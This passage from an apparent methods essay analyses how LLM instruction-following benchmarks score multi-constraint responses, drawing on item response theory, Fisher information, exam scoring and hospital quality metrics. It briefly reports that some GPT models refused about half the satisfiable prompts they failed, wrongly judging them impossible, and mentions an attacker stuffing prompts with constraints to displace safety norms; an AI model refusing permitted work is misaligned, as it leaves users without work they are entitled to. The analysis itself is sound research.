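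In the testlet model, this is an extreme case of local dependence, caused by the test's format. A developer could fix it by removing the notes before the text reaches the checker. Whether it should count as a failure depends on how the output is used. A program that displays everything the model writes would show the notes to a customer, but one that extracts the answer would not.

Limits on response length can have a similar effect. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), including their reasoning. If a model reasons for too long, its answer may be cut off or never begin. Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus 16,384 tokens, and it came second on the strict score. With 4,096, it came tenth. In a separate experiment, a higher limit meant that DeepSeek's strict score dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three. The ranking therefore reflects the chosen limits as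 well as the models' ability to follow constraints.

Refusals also cause many constraints to fail together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, often because they wrongly judged them impossible. The Llama models refused less than 1% of theirs. Like Gemini, GPT-5.4 Pro ranks lower on the per-constraint score (12th) than on the strict score (sixth), but it used tags correctly.

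The gaps are also small for a reason unrelated to dependence, which is that the two scores weight prompts differently. The strict score counts every prompt equally, while the per-constraint score gives more weight to prompts with more constraints. The strict score can therefore be higher than the per-constraint score. For example, a model that satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and one of eight in another has a strict score of 50% and a per-constraint score of 22%.

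This matters most for models that do well on short prompts and badly on long ones. DeepSeek satisfied 80.8% of constraints when there was only one, but about 12% when there were eight or more. If every prompt counted equally, the average share of constraints it satisfied would be above 22.4% and would no longer match its strict score. The two scores therefore match by a coincidence of weighting, which doesn't mean that DeepSeek's responses always passed or failed completely. Gemini ranked second with one constraint and 11th with eight. Its strict score benefits from the short prompts, because almost every model scores close to zero on the long ones.

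Comparing the two scores at the same number of constraints avoids this problem. The strict score then can't exceed the per-constraint score, and the gap between them reflects how failures are spread across responses.

### A check that could not fail

Vasileva also checked the strict ranking with a Rasch model, which is the earlier item response equation with every discrimination set to 1. Each item was a whole prompt, which a response either passed or failed. Estimated ability and strict score gave identical rankings, and Vasileva takes this as confirmation that differences in difficulty between prompts don't distort the strict score.

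But the Rasch model has to reproduce the ranking. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ passes prompt $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r_i=\sum_j x_{ij}$ be the number of prompts it passes. The logarithm of the probability of its results is

$$\sum_j\Big[x_{ij}(\theta_i-b_j)-\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j}\big)\Big] = r_i\theta_i-\sum_j x_{ij}b_j-\sum_j\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j}\big).$$

The ability $\theta_i$ meets the results only in the term $r_i\theta_i$. It doesn't matter which prompts the model passed, only how many. The estimate of ability is the value that solves

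$$\sum_j\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}} = r_i.$$

The left side rises with $\theta_i$, so a model that passes more prompts always gets a higher ability estimate. If two models attempt the same set of prompts, and one passes ten hard prompts while the other passes ten easy ones, they get the same estimate.

Vasileva left out 1,131 prompts that every model passed or every model failed. This lowers each model's count by the same amount, so it could change the ranking only if the models had attempted different prompts. Claude 4.7 Opus did not attempt about 9% of the prompts, mostly because a safety filter blocked them, but its strict score was at least ten points away from the scores of the models ranked next to it. The perfect agreement therefore follows from the equation.

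A statistical model that lets discrimination vary between prompts can produce a different ranking, because it gives more weight to prompts that separate strong systems from weak ones. Vasileva tried one, but the calculation didn't converge, which is unsurprising with only 15 systems. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used results from more than 3,000 systems and a model that also allows for guessing. Compared with their ranking by accuracy, 23% of systems moved by more than ten places on the GSM8K benchmark, and 31% did on HellaSwag.

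Even a successful check of this kind would provide no evidence about whether constraints fail independently, because the calculation uses only one pass or fail per prompt, not the results for individual constraints.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

*ComplexIF* tests independence directly within each model. All 14 models passed more tasks than independence predicts, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three. These differences are large relative to the scores, which are low. A recalculation from the published rates for constraints on form gives an average strict score of 6.2% with three constraints if failures are independent, while the actual average was 12.5%.

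The proposed explanation is that some tasks make all their constraints harder to meet. Of the tasks included in this analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% were solved by all of them. This fits the evidence from Vasileva's repeated attempts, though a task might also go unsolved because one constraint is too hard for every model.

Constraints on tone and audience also fail together. *ComplexIF* has 236 tasks, each with 10 to 14 constraints of this broader kind. If constraints failed independently, each model's constraint pass rate would imply an average strict score of about 26%, but the models scored 42%. The grading method may explain part of this gap, because each judge model grades all of a task's items that programs can't check in a single call. Grading each constraint in a separate call would show how much of the association comes from this.

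With very many constraints, strict scores no longer show whether failures are independent. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one. If failures were independent, a model that satisfied each of 80 rules 95% of the time would pass only 1.7% of prompts. A score near zero is therefore compatible with fairly good performance on each rule and with some dependence between failures.

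Purpura and colleagues looked at pairs of requirements in business writing. Their pairwise compliance metric is the share of responses that satisfy both constraints:

$$\text{PCC}_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of responses that satisfy both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of responses considered}}.$$

The share of responses that satisfy both constraints can't show on its own whether the constraints are related. If each constraint has a pass rate of 90%, independence predicts that 81% of responses will satisfy both, but if each has a pass rate of 81%, the same result means that the two always pass or fail together. Purpura and colleagues therefore also report correlations.

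Some of these fit Vasileva's explanation. In Qwen3 8B, keeping paragraphs short correlates at 0.78 with keeping the body text short, and both depend on how the model divides its text into paragraphs. Others show a real trade-off. In four models, reaching a certain readability level correlates negatively with using required keywords, at −0.28 to −0.34. Some of the keywords, such as "noise cancellation", are long enough to make a text score as harder to read. Negative correlations like these lower the strict score.

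The highest correlations are less reliable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoiding contradictions and using positive language correlate at 0.92. But the model passed the first constraint in 99.95% of relevant responses and the second in 100.00%. With about 2,000 responses per constraint, it failed the first about once and never failed the second. A result that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the 0.92 can't come from these pass-or-fail verdicts. It may come from the judge's finer 0-to-10 scores. If so, the two ratings moved together, but that doesn't show that the model violated both constraints in the same responses.

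Purpura and colleagues also list only correlations above 0.2 or below −0.2, so their average would be much higher than Vasileva's 0.067 even if the underlying data were the same.

Correlations don't show which constraint affects which. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines one constraint as enhancing another if responses that satisfy the first have a higher expected score on the second, and as interfering if they have a lower one. The definitions are meant to capture influence in one direction. For yes-or-no results they can't, because

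$$\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)} = \frac{P(i \text{ and } j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \frac{P(i\mid j)}{P(i)}.$$

If constraint $j$ is twice as likely to be satisfied when $i$ is satisfied than it is overall, then $i$ is also twice as likely when $j$ is satisfied, so this association can't show which constraint affects the other. To find out whether a word limit causes a model to omit the delivery date, the online shop would have to run the same prompts with and without the limit and compare how often the date appears.

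Li and colleagues calculated Yen's Q3, the correlation between results after accounting for ability and difficulty, for pairs of questions in five ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The average was between 0.002 and 0.011, and at most 2.1% of the pairs exceeded the common threshold of 0.2. These near-zero values don't suggest that constraints on one response fail independently, because models answer each benchmark question in a separate response, while the constraints share a text, a prompt and often a judge.

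It would be more relevant to compare pairs of constraints from the same prompt with pairs from different prompts. Vasileva's design would suit this comparison well because the same constraint types recur in thousands of prompts, but 15 models are too few for precise estimates.

### Form and safety

Most of the constraints in these studies concern the form of a text. Vasileva chose types that a program can check with certainty, which excludes tone, factual accuracy and nearly everything that matters for safety. *ComplexIF* and Purpura and colleagues include constraints on meaning, but mostly ones such as audience, persona and clear language. None of the three studies measures how often a model that breaks a formatting rule also discloses personal data.

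Vasileva warns that an attacker might fill a prompt with constraints so that the model drops the safety constraints. That is possible, but the experiments don't test it, and the results for prohibitions are mixed. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 87% of the time when there were eight or more. When an impossible prompt required and prohibited digits, models obeyed the prohibition in 84% to 91% of cases and almost never met the requirement. But when a prompt prohibited a letter and also required words that contained it, they nearly always used the words.

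Safety prohibitions may also correlate differently with other constraints. If the shop's model refuses to answer, it will omit the delivery date and the case number, but it won't disclose another customer's address. Refusals could therefore make the correlation between the privacy norm and the other constraints negative. Confusing two customers in the courier's log would push the correlation up, because the privacy norm would fail along with the others. Since both kinds of failure could be common, the correlations between formatting rules are a poor guide to how safety norms behave.

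## How much information does all-or-nothing scoring lose?

A strict score reduces the judge's verdicts on a response to a single pass or fail, discarding data the evaluator has already collected. This loses nearly all the information the verdicts contain about a model's ability if the model usually violates several constraints per response, but very little if it rarely violates any.

### Fisher information

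Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts that have ten constraints apiece. One model satisfies each constraint independently with probability 50%, and the other with probability 60%. Their expected strict scores are 0.1% and 0.6%. About half the time, neither model passes a single prompt, so both get a strict score of zero. But the first model satisfies about 500 of its 1,000 constraints and the second about 600. Chance typically changes that gap by only about 22, so the better model almost always satisfies more constraints.

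Fisher information puts a number on this difference. It measures how well a result distinguishes between test-takers of nearly equal ability, and it is high when a small change in ability shifts the expected result a lot compared with the chance variation in that result. For a result that is a pass with probability $q$, the information about ability $\theta$ is

$$I = \frac{(dq/d\theta)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

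The numerator reflects how fast the pass rate changes with ability, and the denominator is the variance of one result due to chance. Information from independent results adds up, so a score that keeps half the information estimates ability as precisely as the full data from half as many prompts.

Now take $k$ equally difficult constraints that a model passes independently with probability $p$. Under the item response equation from earlier, with discrimination $a$, the pass rate changes with ability at the rate $a\,p(1-p)$. Each constraint therefore contributes $a^2p(1-p)$, and the number of passes carries the sum of these contributions:

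$$I_{\text{count}} = k\,a^2\,p(1-p).$$

The count loses nothing here, because when all constraints are equally difficult and equally discriminating, it doesn't matter for ability which of them the model passed. The chance of passing all $k$ is $p^k$, which changes at the rate $k\,p^{k-1}\cdot a\,p(1-p)$. Putting this into the definition gives

$$I_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\big[k\,a\,p^k(1-p)\big]^2}{p^k(1-p^k)} = \frac{k^2a^2\,p^k(1-p)^2}{1-p^k},$$

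and dividing by the information in the count gives the share that the strict score keeps:

$$\frac{I_{\text{strict}}}{I_{\text{count}}} = \frac{k\,p^{k-1}(1-p)}{1-p^k}.$$

The table shows this share for different pass rates.

| Constraints per response | $p$ = 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 16% | 61% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 30% | 59% | 79% | 96% |
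| 20 | 0.002% | 6% | 31% | 59% | 91% |

With ten constraints, each met 50% of the time, all-or-nothing scores from 1,000 responses give about as much information about that pass rate as counts of constraints met in ten responses. At a 99% pass rate, they give as much as counts from about 955 responses.

The ratio's numerator is the chance that a response violates exactly one constraint, and its denominator is the chance that it violates at least one. The share of information the strict score keeps is therefore the share of failed responses that have exactly one violation. If every failed response had exactly one, the strict score would lose no information, because knowing that a response failed would be the same as knowing its violation count. In the earlier example of independent failures, about 91% of failed responses had exactly one violation, so the strict score keeps about 91% of the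 information.

An evaluator can estimate the loss from the strict score $S$ alone. If $S$ stays fixed while the number of constraints grows, the share of information it keeps falls towards $-S\ln S/(1-S)$ but never below it. A strict score of 50% keeps at least 69% of the information, a score of 10% at least 26%, and a score of 1% only about 5% if there are many constraints. Benchmarks on which most models score close to zero lose most of the information in their verdicts if they report only the strict score. For very reliable models the loss is small, although the strict score doesn't show which constraints they violate.

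The formula assumes that violations are independent. If they tend to occur together, the count is less informative, so the strict score loses less by comparison. It would lose nothing if all the constraints always passed or failed together. In the earlier testlet example, five constraints had an average pass rate of 50%, and an effect of $+1$ or $-1$ applied to all five. Without the effect, the count carries 1.25 units of information per response and the strict score carries 0.20, or 16% as much. With the effect, the count carries 0.47 and the strict score 0.22, or 46% as much.

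### Scoring a response by its number of passes

An evaluator can take a middle course by treating the whole response as one item and scoring it by the number of constraints it satisfies. This keeps much more information than a pass or fail, and it avoids the mistake of treating verdicts on the same response as independent items. In the partial credit model, a standard item response model for such scores, the chance that a response satisfies $c$ of its $K$ constraints follows from

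$$\frac{P(C=c\mid\theta)}{P(C=c-1\mid\theta)} = e^{\theta-\delta_c}, \qquad c=1,\dots,K,$$

where $\delta_c$ is the ability at which $c$ passes are as likely as $c-1$. The model estimates each $\delta_c$ from the data, so it doesn't require any particular pattern of violations. If one misunderstanding often ruins a whole response, scores of zero will be common and middling scores rare, and the estimates will reflect that.

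Wasis's *Model Penskoran Partial Credit* simulated exam questions made up of several true-or-false statements. In the simulation, estimates of ability became more accurate as the number of score categories increased, and weighted partial credit was more accurate than either unweighted partial credit or right-or-wrong scoring.

Even a score with three levels can recover much of the lost information. Suppose a response earns one point for satisfying all ten constraints, half a point for satisfying more than five but not all, and otherwise nothing. If the pass rate on each constraint is 50%, this score keeps about 65% of the information, compared with 1% for the strict score. At 90% it keeps 61%, hardly more than the strict score's 59%, because nearly every response satisfies more than five constraints and so earns at least half a point.

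The number of passes has two drawbacks. Passing three constraints out of four is different from passing three out of ten, so the $\delta_c$ have to vary with the prompt, and a benchmark with 16 systems can't estimate hundreds of them. The count also treats all violations alike, so the shop's model is penalized no more for disclosing Mr Reyes's address than for exceeding the word limit.

### Scoring rules in examinations

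Medical and dental schools face the same choice when one exam question has several parts. In a multiple true-false question, the student marks each of several statements as true or false. In a pick-N question, the student is told how many options are correct and must select that many. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) collected 41 scoring methods from the literature and applied 40 of them to the same answers from dental students in Göttingen. The students gave 1,931 answers to 48 pick-N questions and 828 answers to 18 true-false questions, most with five or six parts.

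Depending on the scoring method, the average score per question ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 for pick-N questions and from 0.02 to 0.96 for true-false questions. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the averages were 0.75 for pick-N and 0.51 for true-false. When each correctly marked part earned an equal fraction of a point, they were 0.90 and 0.86. The minimum of 0.02 is what one would get by awarding a point for a perfect answer and subtracting a point for any other, so it contains the same information as the 0.51.

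All-or-nothing scoring produced a much larger gap between the two question types than giving credit for each part did. The pick-N format probably explains much of this. A student who selects a wrong option has usually left out a right one, so errors come in pairs and affect fewer questions. Multiplying the average pass rate for each part predicts perfect answers on 47% to 59% of pick-N questions, depending on the number of options, but the actual figure was 75%. For true-false questions, where students can get one statement wrong without affecting another, the prediction of 41% to 47% was closer to the actual 51%.

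Kanzow and colleagues compared average scores, which show how lenient a rule is but not how well it separates strong students from weak ones. *Pick-N multiple choice-exams* (Bauer, Holzer and colleagues, 2011) also measured reliability, using six internal medicine exams with 1,255 students and 180 pick-N questions. Both partial-credit rules had better psychometric results than all-or-nothing scoring. The rule with a single half-point step was slightly more reliable than the one that gave a fraction of a point for each correct choice.

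A thesis on true-false questions, *Influence of Different Scoring Algorithms for Multiple True-False Items* (2018), also favours the half-point rule, partly because it left the fewest students with ambiguous results at the pass mark. A coarser rule can do better than credit for every part, probably because it rewards guessing less. A student who guesses on five true-false statements gets half of them right on average, so credit for every part rewards luck, and a threshold removes some of that reward.

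*A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods* (Tsai and Suen, 1993) found no statistically significant differences in reliability between six ways of scoring true-false questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because the expected effect is modest. With five or six statements and an average pass rate of 86%, as in Göttingen, the formula above implies that all-or-nothing scoring keeps 66% to 72% of the information. A loss of 30% would reduce a reliability of 0.75 to about 0.68, a drop that a single study could easily miss. Many language models have much lower pass rates on difficult benchmarks, so all-or-nothing scoring can lose far more information there than in these exams.

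### Scoring rules in hospital care

Hospitals have to give each patient several treatments, and regulators want to summarise how often they do. "Opportunity scoring" usually divides the number of treatments that patients received by the number for which they were eligible, which makes it a per-constraint score. "All-or-none scoring" counts the patients who received everything, like a strict score. *Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 145 studies that combined such measures. Of these studies, 59% used opportunity scoring with equal weights and 33% used all-or-none scoring. Only a quarter gave any reason for their choice.

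When nearly every patient gets nearly every treatment, opportunity scores bunch together near 100% and all-or-none scores spread out. This is one argument for all-or-none scoring, but chance variation grows along with the spread. Suppose two hospitals each treat 500 patients who need six treatments. One hospital delivers each treatment 94% of the time and the other 96%, independently of the other treatments. Their opportunity scores differ by two percentage points and their all-or-none scores by about nine. But the difference in opportunity scores is about 5.0 times the standard error of one hospital's score, while the difference in all-or-none scores is only 4.7 times, so all-or-none scoring makes it slightly harder to tell which hospital is better.

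In *An evaluation of composite indicators of hospital acute myocardial infarction care*, Simms, Batin and colleagues (2013) compared scoring rules on the records of 136,392 heart attack patients from 199 hospitals. Each patient could receive five drugs and a place in a rehabilitation programme. The median hospital had an opportunity score of 95.0% and an all-or-none score of 80.9%. The choice of rule also changed the hospitals' rankings. With opportunity scoring, 52.2% of hospitals fell outside the range expected around the national median, compared with 37.7% with all-or-none scoring. Simms and colleagues concluded that all-or-none scoring performed worst, partly because its scores were not significantly associated with deaths within 30 days.

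The information formula can't explain this large a gap, since all-or-none scoring should keep about 88% of the information with six treatments and a pass rate of 95%. All-or-none scoring also left fewer patients to analyse, which would make unusual hospitals harder to identify. And if the expected range for opportunity scores was calculated as if each patient's six treatments were independent, it was too narrow, and some of the 52.2% may have stood out only by chance.

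*Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care* (2011) reached the opposite conclusion about rankings, using data on 194,245 heart attack patients in 334 American hospitals. Hospitals' opportunity scores and all-or-none scores correlated at 0.98, and the rankings based on them correlated at 0.93. The two scores also had almost the same correlation with deaths within 30 days, at −0.25 for opportunity scoring and −0.24 for all-or-none scoring.

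The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Among 334 hospitals, a rank correlation of 0.93 between scoring rules still means that a hospital typically moves about 36 places when the rule changes. That correlation is high enough for a researcher to conclude that the rules broadly agree, but a drop of 36 places matters to the hospital. A high correlation can also hide changes that matter on a leaderboard of language models, where readers often care about differences of one or two places.

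### Rubric Response Theory

If some constraints reveal more about ability than others, even counting the passes loses information. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) developed Rubric Response Theory, which gives constraints different weights. They use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The usual score adds up fixed points for the criteria the response satisfies.

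In this method, the test-taker is a single response rather than a model. Response $i$ has a quality $z_i$, and the chance that it satisfies criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ and $a_j$ are again difficulty and discrimination, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. A neural network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The response's score is its most probable quality given the whole pattern of verdicts, starting from the assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution.

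Unexpected verdicts shift the estimate most. If a response had a 10% chance of satisfying a criterion, a pass shifts the estimate nine times as much as a failure would, and the reverse is true at 90%.

Yazdani and colleagues prove a limit on how informative any score can be. Let $T$ be any number calculated from the verdicts on a response of quality $z$. If the verdicts are independent given $z$, then

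$$\frac{\big(\tfrac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[T\mid z]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(T\mid z)} \;\le\; \sum_j I_j(z),$$

where $I_j(z)$ is the Fisher information in criterion $j$. The left side compares how fast the expected score changes with quality to how much the score varies by chance. Apart from shifting or rescaling, only one score reaches the limit at a given quality, the weighted sum

$$\sum_j w_j\,(x_{ij}-P_{ij}), \qquad w_j = \frac{a_j\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})},$$

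where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $\phi$ is the normal density. Because the best weights depend on quality, no fixed set of points is best at every quality level once two criteria have different parameters. The limit applies to a strict score too, and the table above shows how far that score falls short when all criteria are alike.

Equal points can still come very close to the limit. For two criteria with the same discrimination and pass rates of 50% and 99%, equal points keep 98% of the information. Differences in discrimination matter more. If both pass rates are 50% but the discriminations are 2 and 0.5, equal points keep only 74%. That 26% loss is still small compared with the 99% that strict scoring loses for a weak model facing ten constraints.

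The experiments also suggest that simply counting satisfied criteria works well. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. For each criterion, they measured how often a response that passed had a higher prediction than one that failed. The full model and the plain share of other criteria satisfied both reached 65.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, their method raised the average share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 percentage points more than fixed points per criterion did. On two other models, the difference was at most 0.2 points in either direction. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point difference could partly be chance.

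Fisher information may be more useful for deciding which criteria to check. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by judging only the half of each rubric that seemed most informative, and the result was within 0.1 points of training with fixed points on the full rubric.

### One quality or several

Rubric Response Theory assumes that a single quality accounts for the relationship between any two criteria in a rubric. To test this, Yazdani and colleagues fitted the model separately to 48 responses for each prompt and calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one verdict reduces uncertainty about another. The fitted quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the mutual information between pairs of criteria, depending on the dataset. The remaining dependence was concentrated in pairs of similarly worded criteria, which may test nearly the same thing.

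These percentages are high, but they are shares of a weak dependence. The average correlation between two criteria was only 0.04 to 0.12, similar to the 0.067 that Vasileva found for constraints on form. A single quality can therefore explain most of what two criteria share and still leave most of the variation in each unexplained. This is also why the other verdicts predicted a hidden verdict only moderately well.

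The method also assumes that higher quality makes a response more likely to satisfy each criterion. That is reasonable for most of the medical and scientific rubrics in these experiments, because someone who understands the subject tends to give an answer that is better in many ways. It is less reasonable for a safety norm that has little to do with the rest of the task. For example, refusing makes a response more likely to satisfy the shop's privacy norm but less likely to satisfy its delivery-date norm, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar trade-off across models. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities instead of one for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

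Because discrimination has to be positive, their model can't represent a norm that becomes harder to satisfy as quality rises. At best, it can give such a norm a discrimination near zero, which leaves the norm with almost no influence on the score. Suppose the shop's privacy norm has a discrimination of 0.1 and its other three norms have a discrimination of 1, all with the same difficulty. The reply that disclosed Mr Reyes's address then scores higher than one that protected his data but exceeded the word limit. This ranking is correct as an estimate of the quality that the other three norms share, but no shop would want to rank its replies that way. The model weights a norm by how informative its verdict is about quality, so the norm's importance has to be judged separately.

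Combining unrelated norms can also make comparisons between models less reliable. In *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators*, Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 hospitals with 500 or 1,000 patients each. They combined three yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, readmission and a long stay, into a five-level severity scale. They then calculated how much of the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance, both for the scale and for each outcome alone.

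The result depended on whether hospitals that did well on one outcome also did well on the others. When the correlation between these hospital effects was zero or negative, the combined scale was never more reliable than the best single outcome. At a correlation of 0.25, it was more reliable than all three outcomes in half of the scenarios, and at 0.5 or above it was more reliable in every scenario. When all three outcomes were equally common, the correlation had to reach 0.75 before the scale was always more reliable. Doubling the number of patients made no noticeable difference.

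Austin and colleagues used a severity scale rather than an all-or-none score, so their thresholds don't apply exactly to strict scores, but the same underlying problem does. If one model is better at protecting data and another at giving complete answers, their strengths partly cancel out in a combined score, and the ranking depends more on chance. The relevant correlation is between models' pass rates on different norms. It can be negative even if each model's violations tend to occur in the same responses. An evaluator therefore has to compare many models' pass rates on each norm before assuming one number can rank them.

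## When is an all-or-nothing rule the right one?

An all-or-nothing rule can be the right basis for a decision even though it discards information. It matters whether a single response has to meet every requirement or the model as a whole does, and the two are easy to confuse.

### One response or the whole model

A response-level rule, such as strict scoring, requires a response to satisfy every constraint placed on it. A model-level rule sets a minimum pass rate, or bar, for each norm and requires the model to clear every bar.

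Suppose five norms apply to every response, and a model must satisfy each one at least 95% of the time. A model that satisfies each norm 98% of the time meets all five requirements. But if its violations are independent, its strict score is $0.98^5$, or 90.4%, so it would fail if the required strict score were 95%. Any model with a strict score of at least 95% meets all five requirements.

Clinical trials involve the same distinction. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, uses migraine as an example. A migraine drug should relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. One trial design compares the drug with a placebo on each outcome separately and requires an improvement in both. Another requires the share of patients free of both symptoms after two hours to be higher with the drug than with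 the placebo.

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 20% of the placebo group are free of pain, and the same patients are free of the other symptom. In the drug group, 40% are free of pain and 40% are free of the other symptom, but only 20% are free of both. The drug passes under the first design but fails under the second. The FDA says that the choice to combine outcomes within each patient should generally be based on clinical rather than statistical considerations.

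For the online shop, the right rule depends on what you want to know. The customer with the missing lamp receives one reply, so she cares whether everything in it is right. Someone responsible for data protection needs to know how often the model discloses other people's data, whether or not those replies have the right case number.

### Harms that nothing can offset

One argument for an all-or-nothing rule is that no amount of good work makes up for certain harms. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) studied a dental licensing exam that follows this principle. Candidates can make several minor errors and still pass if their total score is high enough, but a single "domain critical" error fails them. For example, a candidate fails for drilling so deep that the tooth needs a crown instead of a filling.

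In the three exams that distinguished minor from critical errors, candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures. In 22 of those, the total score was high enough to pass and only a critical error caused the failure, so a purely compensatory rule would have passed them.

The shop's privacy norm is a good candidate for similar treatment. It is a hard norm if no other success can make up for violating it. For example, giving another customer the correct case number does not help Mr Reyes, whose address the model disclosed.

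However, this argument justifies a veto only for hard norms. Strict scoring also applies a veto to the word limit, where a violation does little harm. The dental exams had a fourth part, on root canals, in which every error was critical. Candidates failed 20% of those procedures, compared with 4% of the others. Treating every error as critical may be right for root canals, but a veto needs a separate justification for each kind of error.

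Failing a reply for breaking any one norm can even hide an increase in serious harm. A strict score resembles the combined outcome of a heart trial that counts patients who have a heart attack, have a stroke or die. The FDA warns that such an outcome can mislead if its components differ greatly in importance, because it can improve while the most serious component gets worse. Suppose the shop's old model exceeds the word limit in 200 of 1,000 replies and discloses personal data in five others. A new model exceeds the limit in 100 and discloses data in 50 others. The strict score rises from 79.5% to 85%, although disclosures have increased tenfold.

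A veto also makes the result depend heavily on a single verdict. In the dental exams, an error counted only if at least two examiners saw it. Examiners recorded 280 critical errors, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 of them (40%). If confirmation hadn't been required, many more candidates would have failed, some perhaps for errors they hadn't made.

### Outputs that are useless unless complete

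An all-or-nothing rule suits outputs that are worth little unless every part is right, such as Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' legal templates. In these outputs, the value of meeting one constraint depends on meeting the others.

Nolan and Berwick (2006) published a well-known defence of all-or-none measurement in medicine in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Critics soon pointed out that it treats very different failures alike. Van Matre, for example, described three diabetes patients who each need five elements of care. Patient A receives all five, patient B almost all, and patient C none, but B and C count as equal failures.

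Nolan and Berwick conceded the point in their reply, *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality*. They said their measure was meant to distinguish A from B, and that comparing B with C would need a different one. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011), who compared scoring methods for doctors' diabetes care, similarly say that researchers use all-or-none scoring to measure ideal care, while a weighted average lets them identify unusually poor care.

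Another critic, Chelmowski, objected that a foot examination one week late would count the same as one several years late. Nolan and Berwick answered that this happens whenever someone turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. They recommended all-or-none measurement mainly for things that are yes-or-no by nature, such as whether a doctor prescribed a needed drug. By that standard, a word limit is a poor candidate for an all-or-nothing rule, and a requirement to include a case number is a better one.

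But partial success can still be valuable even if every element is yes-or-no by nature. A diabetes patient benefits from a needed drug even if nobody has examined her feet, so the idea that incomplete care is useless does little to support the all-or-none measure for diabetes.

When clinicians complained that they were already trying as hard as they could, Nolan and Berwick replied that trying harder wasn't the answer. Their main argument was that combining several measures makes flaws in the whole system easier to see and puts responsibility on the organisations that should be supporting doctors and nurses. A strict score can do the same for a company that deploys a language model, since a customer's experience depends on the model, the instructions and the surrounding software together. The drawback is that the score shows that the system often fails but not where.

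A rule can also require the essential parts and allow leeway on the rest, as *CFBench* does with its primary and secondary requirements. The FDA gives an example from rheumatoid arthritis. Under the American College of Rheumatology's scoring system, a patient counts as responding to treatment if they improve in two specific aspects of the disease and in at least three of five others.

### Averages and the hardest requirement

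An average can reward a developer for neglecting a difficult norm and improving easier ones. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), which combines four measures of the quality of a model's reasoning, shows how an average can hide a failure on one measure. If three measures are at 0.9 and the fourth drops to zero, the average is still about 0.68.

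Taking the lowest of the four measures would give a score of zero, but a single badly calibrated measure could then decide the result. The paper's compromise is a geometric mean, which for $K$ equally weighted values is

$$G = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_K)^{1/K}.$$

The geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, and otherwise it changes smoothly. The paper calls it non-compensatory, but strong results can still offset weak ones unless a value is close to zero. For a model that always satisfies four norms and satisfies the fifth 80% of the time, the geometric mean is 95.6% and the ordinary average is 96%. If the fifth norm's pass rate is 20%, the geometric mean is still 72%. For a single response with yes-or-no verdicts, the geometric mean is identical to the all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if every constraint holds and 0 otherwise.

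Strict scoring also gives developers less reason to work on the hardest norm than one might expect. If violations are independent, raising the pass rate $p_j$ by a small amount raises the strict score $S$ by $S/p_j$ times that amount. Take pass rates of 70%, 100%, 80% and 80%, as in the shop's original table. Adding one percentage point to the 70% norm raises the strict score by 0.64 points, and adding one to an 80% norm raises it by 0.56. If the 70% norm takes twice as much work per point to improve, the developer gains more by working on the 80% norms. The incentive is weaker still for norms that rarely apply.

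Setting a separate bar for each norm prevents this kind of neglect, because a good result on one norm can't make up for missing the bar on another. But a single badly calibrated measure could still decide the result, since a badly chosen bar, or a judge that is wrong about one norm, can fail an otherwise good model.

### Wrong verdicts near a cutoff

With each additional cutoff, there is another point at which a small measurement error can change the result. *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores* (Kroc and Olvera Astivia, 2021) studies tests that people pass only if they score above a cutoff on every scale. Scores on each scale are normally distributed, and the cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean. A person counts as unreliably classified if a change of 0.2 standard deviations could change the result.

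In a simulated sample, about 9% of people were unreliably classified with one scale and 16% with two uncorrelated scales. When the two scales were correlated at 0.85, the share was only about 10%, because the second scale mostly repeated the first. Calculating the shares directly from the normal distribution gives 9.7%, 16.2% and 11.8%, so adding a highly correlated second scale increases unreliable classification slightly more than it did in the simulation.

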